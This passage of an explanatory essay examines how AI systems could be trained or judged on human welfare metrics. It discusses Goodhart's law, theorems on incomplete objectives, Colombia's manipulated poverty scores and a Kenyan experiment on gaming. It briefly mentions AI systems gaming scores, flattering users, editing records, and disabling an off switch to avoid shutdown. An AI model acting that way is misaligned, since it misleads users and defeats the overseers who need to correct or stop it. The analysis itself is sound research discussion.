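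Comparisons like that are expensive, so Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Suppose this model first predicts that a user will rate the clarity of her decision at 5 out of 10. Its prediction falls to 4 after the assistant's first reply and rises to 7 after the second, and a month later she reports 8. If the assistant's reward is the change at each step, it receives −1, 3 and 1, which add up to her final rating minus the original prediction. The assistant gets feedback on each reply, and it can't raise the total by making things worse and then repairing them. Anderson and colleagues note that this kind of method helps identify which replies mattered, but someone still has to decide which outcome to aim for.

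In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most alignment research tries to prevent harm, and that developers should also build systems that actively support flourishing, as users and communities define it for themselves. This would affect every stage of development, from choosing training text to designing a memory that tracks a user's long-term goals. To evaluate these systems, they would follow people over time and record changes in mood, loneliness, independence, skill and resilience.

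All three proposals need data about the same people over long periods. Denton and colleagues point out that diaries and repeated surveys are difficult to run on a large scale, and that it is hard to trace changes in people's lives to a model's behaviour because so much else affects them. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises average life satisfaction by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2. A randomised trial that surveyed people only once would need about 6,300 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Surveying them beforehand as well would reduce that number, but although the trial would show which version was better, it still wouldn't show which of that version's thousands of replies had helped.

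Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up questions also threaten privacy, and want them to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. But if answering is voluntary, the users who respond may differ from those who don't. For example, people who have become dependent on a chatbot may be the least likely to fill in a survey about it.

### Whether the later measures are subjective

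A measure taken a month later can still be subjective. The instruments that Anderson and colleagues name, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler (a questionnaire about several aspects of flourishing), both rely on self-reports, as do ratings of regret and clarity. A randomised trial would account for harsh raters like Ben, because about as many would end up in each group. It wouldn't correct for people like Chitra if the chatbot taught them to expect less, since their ratings would rise even though their circumstances hadn't improved.

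Some of the proposed outcomes are easier for outsiders to check. Anderson and colleagues mention progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest testing whether an assistant helps someone complete a task while building the skills to do it alone later. An examiner could take the assistant away and watch whether the person can still do the task. This comes close to measuring a capability, but it wouldn't suit every task, because many people don't want to learn how to do some things themselves, such as filing a tax return.

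Laukkonen and colleagues also want quick measures that predict long-term flourishing, such as changes in how independent, competent and connected to others a user feels. These measures would give developers faster feedback, but they are subjective, and researchers would need long-term studies to show that they predict flourishing. Until then, training on them would still mean training on users' immediate reactions, though probably better chosen ones.

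### People who never use the chatbot

These tests and proposals mostly measure what happens to the user. The Flourishing AI Benchmark deliberately leaves out job losses and environmental harm. ImpactBench's stated subject is the effect of AI on individual users, though some of its metrics cover other people, such as whether a model discriminates between job applicants.

The three 2026 papers recognise that this is too narrow. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people and check whether some groups receive more flattery or criticism than others. Denton and colleagues worry about effects that no individual would notice, such as people contributing less to shared knowledge because they can get answers from a chatbot. Laukkonen and colleagues include families, communities and the natural world in their idea of flourishing.

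But the questionnaires would still go only to users. If a chatbot encourages a user to break off contact with her sister, the user can report a month later that she has no regrets, and nobody asks the sister. Developers could survey some of the people around users, with their consent, or limit what a model may encourage users to do to others. Neither would cover everyone a model affects. For example, someone who loses a job because an employer adopted the chatbot would not appear in the transcripts or the follow-ups.

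A well-being mode is less paternalistic if users choose it themselves and can overrule its advice. This works mainly for personal assistants, because the city's residents can't each choose a different rule for dividing the same 12 units.

### What developers say they train for

Denton and colleagues work at Google, and Laukkonen's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their papers are research proposals, not accounts of how those companies train their models.

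Laukkonen and colleagues survey methods that AI developers have published, and these mainly concern how a model behaves. Anthropic has described training its models to have traits such as curiosity and honesty, OpenAI has published a specification of how its models should behave, and both have tested their models for political even-handedness. These can all be good for users, but none measures how users' lives go. OpenAI's account of an update that made its model flatter users also showed that the company had included user ratings among its training signals.

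OpenAI staff worked with academic researchers on a randomised trial of extended chatbot use (Fang and colleagues, 2025). Laukkonen and colleagues cite the trial as an example of tracking people's mood and loneliness. A company can learn from such a trial that its product is affecting people, but it still has to decide whether to change how it trains its models.

Anderson and colleagues would require any company that markets a well-being mode to state what it optimises the mode for and how it evaluates the mode. The company would also have to repeat the same tests after every major update and publish how often the model endorses or challenges what users say. Outsiders could then see whether a new version had become more flattering, even if they couldn't yet tell whether its users were better off.

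## What happens when the measure is optimised

When a company publishes its chatbot's score on a well-being test, its engineers have a reason to raise the score, and they may do so without improving anyone's life. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, now called Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law has exceptions, since a student who sets out to raise her chemistry mark may do it by learning chemistry. But it holds often enough to worry anyone who wants to make a welfare metric an AI system's objective.

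### How a score comes apart from welfare

The simplest problem is that the score leaves something out. If the city's system is scored only on residents' incomes and health, it may sell a park to pay for a clinic, and the score won't reflect what people lost.

A score can also be misleading when it covers the right things but contains errors. Suppose the system compares 100 ways of running the benefits office. Their true effects on welfare follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do the errors in measuring them. The top-scoring option will appear about 3.5 points better than average, but only about half of that will be real, because the option with the highest score tends to have an error in its favour. With 10,000 options, the top scorer will appear about 5.4 points better than average, of which about 2.7 will be real. Comparing more options still finds a better one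 in this example, but the overestimate grows from 1.8 to 2.7 points.

Another mistake is to treat a sign of welfare as a cause of it. Suppose richer people tend to receive more phone calls, so a model uses calls to predict wealth. A system that has to raise a district's predicted wealth could have a computer call everyone twice a day, which would raise the prediction without making anyone richer.

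Finally, people and AI systems can game a score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. Gabriel describes an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points, never finishing the race. A system scored on how many unemployed people find work could similarly steer the hardest cases onto sickness benefits, where they no longer count as unemployed.

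### When the score covers only some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete score can do. In its model, a person cares about $L$ goods and always wants more of each. Each good has a minimum level, and because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one good means less of another. The person gives a robot a score that depends on only $J$ of the goods, where $J < L$, and the robot changes the world until the score is as high as it can go.

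Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every good outside the score ends up at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled while some unscored good is still above its minimum. It could reduce that good slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored good, so it had not yet reached the highest score.

One of their examples is a video site with four goals that scores only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The same arithmetic applies to a city whose welfare is the sum of income, health, friendship and green space. Suppose none of the four can fall below 0, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The system's score is income plus health.

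| | Income | Health | Friendship | Green space | Score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Welfare rises at first, because the residents start with very little income and poor health. It then falls until they are worse off than when they started, even though the score keeps rising. The last step is the most wasteful, because it raises the score by only about 0.14 and lowers the residents' friendship and green space by 2 points.

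Welfare can fall only so far in this example because every good has a minimum of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result covers cases where it can fall much further. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of a good is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. Under this assumption, if an unscored good can fall low enough, the robot will eventually push welfare below any given level, whichever goods the designer scored and however the robot raises the score.

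These theorems describe the end point of optimisation, which may be far from the results after a year. They also assume that the robot can affect everything people care about and that all goods compete for the same resources. In practice, some goods support others. If lonely people fall ill more often, a system scored on health has a reason to protect friendship, but only to the extent that this improves health.

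*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a score can also fail by including too much. In its main example, a robot gets a small reward for a step that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the robot must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It therefore gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step than by reaching the goal. This is a particular concern for metrics such as income and wealth, which are means to other ends. A financial assistant given a small reward for its user's savings might keep her saving for a holiday she never takes.

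### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began sending interviewers door to door for a Census of the Poor. A formula turned each household's answers about its family members, housing, utilities, education and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal officials chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers.

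In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the eligibility formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

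The two economists also searched for families who had given almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

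Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and their results mostly matched the recorded scores. Whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

The gap at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests politicians were using insurance to win votes. Families may have cheated as well. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions and lending one another children. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the 2011 version of the study, put the manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

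### Rules that expect people to game them

In a later paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested whether a rule could account for gaming in advance. For a field experiment in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how the owners used their phones. Kenyan lenders use similar apps and data to decide whom to lend to.

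Their model of gaming is simple. Suppose someone naturally sends $x$ texts a week and a rule pays her $\beta$ for each text. Changing her behaviour by $d$ texts earns her $\beta d$ but costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$ in trouble, where $c$ measures how hard texts are to fake. She does best by choosing $d = \beta/c$, so the rule will see

$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

A standard method picks the weights that best fit $x$, how people behave when nothing depends on it, while the researchers' method picks those that best fit $x^*$, how people will behave once they know the rule. To estimate $c$, the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour at a time, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Texts were easier to fake than calls.

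Participants with higher incomes tended to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for guessing income subtracted about 0.4 cents per text. With $c$ at 0.035, this should lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The new rule subtracted only 0.1 cents per text, which should lead her to send about 3 fewer.

In the final part of the experiment, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard rule or a new one, and either kept the formula secret or showed it to them with a calculator. The typical errors in what people were paid, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess, were as follows:

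| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing it with a disclosed rule that anticipated gaming raised the error by only 9.3%. For the income rule alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

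The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about how to find poor people. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, the payments were small, and people were trying to look rich. Someone applying for benefits would be trying to look poor, which may be easier or harder than looking rich.

Gaming the rules was also about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. If everyone shifted their behaviour equally, their ranking would stay the same, but when some people are better at gaming, money moves to them from people who are honest, busy or unsure how the system works.

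### A rule that people can check

Justifying a rule publicly requires letting people check how it applies to them, but anyone who can do that can also work out how to game it. In Colombia, the gap at the cutoff appeared almost as soon as officials learned the formula. In Kenya, even the better rule was less accurate when people could see it.

Keeping the formula secret isn't a satisfactory solution. Ana can't contest a score if she doesn't know what went into it, and determined people can often work out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to decipher a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in one day. People with time and skill are the most likely to work out a secret formula, so secrecy may increase their advantage over everyone else.

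Openness can also help prevent cheating. Camacho and Conover found some evidence that the gap at 47 was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation. The officials who manipulated the scores already knew the formula, so keeping it from residents would only have made the officials harder to catch.

Choosing measures that are hard to raise without doing some good also helps. The bus company can improve its score for working ramps by repairing the ramps or by deceiving an inspector, which is risky. Sending fewer texts is free, does nobody any good, and may mean that someone hears less from her friends. The ramp measure is also easier to justify to Ana because it records something she needs rather than something associated with having money.

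### Slow effects, missing people and surveillance

Some of the most important effects of a policy take years to appear. If the city's system funds a nursery, the children may be healthier and earn more 20 years later, but a system that learns from this year's incomes will choose cash grants instead. Developers can reward it for early signs, such as attendance or test scores, but these are proxies, and the system may raise them in ways that don't last. By the time the children are adults, it will also be hard to separate the nursery's effects from those of their schools and the economy.

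The same delay makes gaming hard to notice. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a social media company may need years to learn that foreign actors have gamed its ranking algorithm.

Ruan and colleagues observe that few studies estimate how using a chatbot affects people, compared with not using one. The trial by Fang and colleagues compared kinds of conversation, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without a chatbot. Ruan and colleagues also worry that people who spend less time with others may gradually lose the ability to connect with them.

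A score can't reflect people who aren't in the data. Only 785 of Colombia's 1,120 municipalities appear in the Census of the Poor, though these contained 86.5% of the population. The Kenyan study included only people who owned a smartphone and could travel to the research centre, so it probably missed the poorest.

When the people missing from the data are the worst off, optimisation can make things worse for them. Suppose three residents have scores of 2, 6 and 7, which average 5. If the first loses her home and drops out of the city's records, the average rises to 6.5. A system that maximised the average would get a better result by losing track of her, and one that helped the lowest-scoring resident on record would help somebody else instead. To prevent this, the city would have to keep counting people who disappear from its data, at their last known score or lower, until someone finds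 them.

Collecting better data usually means watching people more closely. The Kenyan app tracked more than 1,000 features of phone use, including when people called and texted, which apps they used and where they went, though it didn't record what they said. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) estimate in an appendix that the hardest feature to fake was the share of time people spent within half a kilometre of the research centre. A designer who wants a rule that people can't game may therefore want to use some of the most intrusive data.

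Participants in the experiment agreed to this and were paid, but someone who needs a loan or a benefit is less free to refuse. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that algorithmic credit scoring is already expanding in Nairobi. Capability measures could require even more data than credit scores, because an official who wants to know whether a woman is free to leave her house may have to find out about her husband as well as whether she has a bus pass.

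### Whether checkable measures fail more badly than satisfaction

Measures that outsiders can check are more likely to leave something out. A list of goods may omit friendship, but a resident rating her whole life can take account of anything she notices. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem therefore counts more directly against an index of income and health than against honest ratings of life satisfaction.

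But people have a reason to misreport a rating that determines who gets money, and the rating can't be checked against a document such as a payslip. In the Kenyan model, $c$ is therefore close to 0, so even a small reward changes the answers a lot. Since some people are more willing to exaggerate than others, a rule designed to account for this would put almost no weight on ratings.

Cheating on a checkable measure also tends to leave evidence. Camacho and Conover could identify suspicious records years later because 45,000 people are very unlikely to have the same score by chance. If 45,000 people had all rated their lives 3, nobody could have shown which of them were lying. The discovery came too late to help the families who had gone without insurance, but it showed other governments what to guard against.

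An AI system can also affect the two kinds of measure in different ways. A chatbot can make someone more satisfied by flattering her, but flattery won't change her payslip. A system that controls the payroll records could alter them, so the city would need records the system can't edit.

Checkable measures seem safer as targets where people or AI systems have strong reasons to game the score, but they are more dangerous where the measures omit something important, because the score may keep rising while people's lives get worse. One of the few ways to detect this is to ask a sample of residents how their lives are going, with no consequences attached to their answers.

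### What the remedies require

One of several remedies is to stop before the score reaches its maximum. In the four-good example, if the city stopped at 90% of the highest possible score, total welfare would be about 18.9, compared with 16 at the start and 14.1 at the maximum. Gabriel mentions two ideas of this kind. Satisficing requires only that people have enough of certain goods, and a quantilizer is designed to be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. It is hard to know where to stop because the score does not show when welfare is falling. At 99% of the maximum, welfare is already back to 16.

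Giving manipulable data less weight can also reduce gaming. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik study designers who commit in advance to a lower weight than would seem best once the data are in. People then gain less from faking the data, but the designer has to keep the commitment even when the latest data seem to justify a larger weight.

Floors protect goods that the score leaves out. With a floor of 3 under both friendship and green space, the city would end up with a total of about 18.8. Someone would have to measure friendship to enforce the floor, but only well enough to notice when it was very low. Ruan and colleagues' approval rules include floors of this kind. However, a cutoff for receiving help can encourage cheating. In Colombia, a family qualified for the insurance with a score of 47 but not 48, so a tiny change in its answers could decide whether it qualified. A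 benefit that shrank gradually as scores rose would have given people less reason to cheat near any particular score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the robot to change anything outside its score. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but this can rule out useful changes. At the start of the example, friendship and green space use up almost all the resources, so if both must stay at 7, income and health can't rise. The designer would also have to tell the robot what to leave alone, which is hard if the score is incomplete because nobody could list everything that mattered.

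Regularly revising the measure works better in the model. The city could begin by scoring income and health, which residents lack most, then check both often and stop at 5 of each, where welfare peaks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a process improves welfare if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can waste resources freely, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

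They also prove that combining revision with the ban on side effects eventually reaches the best possible outcome. In each round, people score the good they would most like more of and the one they could most easily spare, while the robot leaves the rest alone. In the example, two rounds would be enough. The robot could first trade friendship for income until both were 5, then green space for health. But people would have to know how much of each good they had and how much they valued it, which they didn't know when they left friendship out.

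Revising a rule can fail when people change their behaviour in response to each new version. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the designer repeatedly refitted a standard rule to people's latest behaviour. The rule put a large weight on an easily faked behaviour, dropped that weight once people had faked the behaviour, and restored it when they stopped. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. A designer revising a welfare metric therefore needs to predict how people will respond to the new version, as well as correct the flaws in the old one.

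Measures held back for audit can show when a revision is needed. Camacho and Conover used national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 to check that the gap at 47 didn't come from real changes in poverty. Nobody could get insurance by answering those surveys differently, and scores calculated from them had no gap. An audit measure stays reliable only while nobody gains from raising it. If the city replaced its AI system every time the survey results were poor, developers would start building systems to do well on the survey. Changing the questions and keeping the results from developers for a while would slow this down.

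Most of these remedies depend on human review, since someone has to read the survey, revise the score and be able to stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument for revision depends on the robot not interfering with it. That can't be taken for granted, because some objectives, including Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, can give a robot reason to disable its off switch. The reviewers may also have interests of their own. People were involved at every stage of Colombia's poverty score, and some of them probably falsified it. The city would do better to include reviewers who gain nothing from a higher score, and to let residents such as Ana see and challenge their own records.
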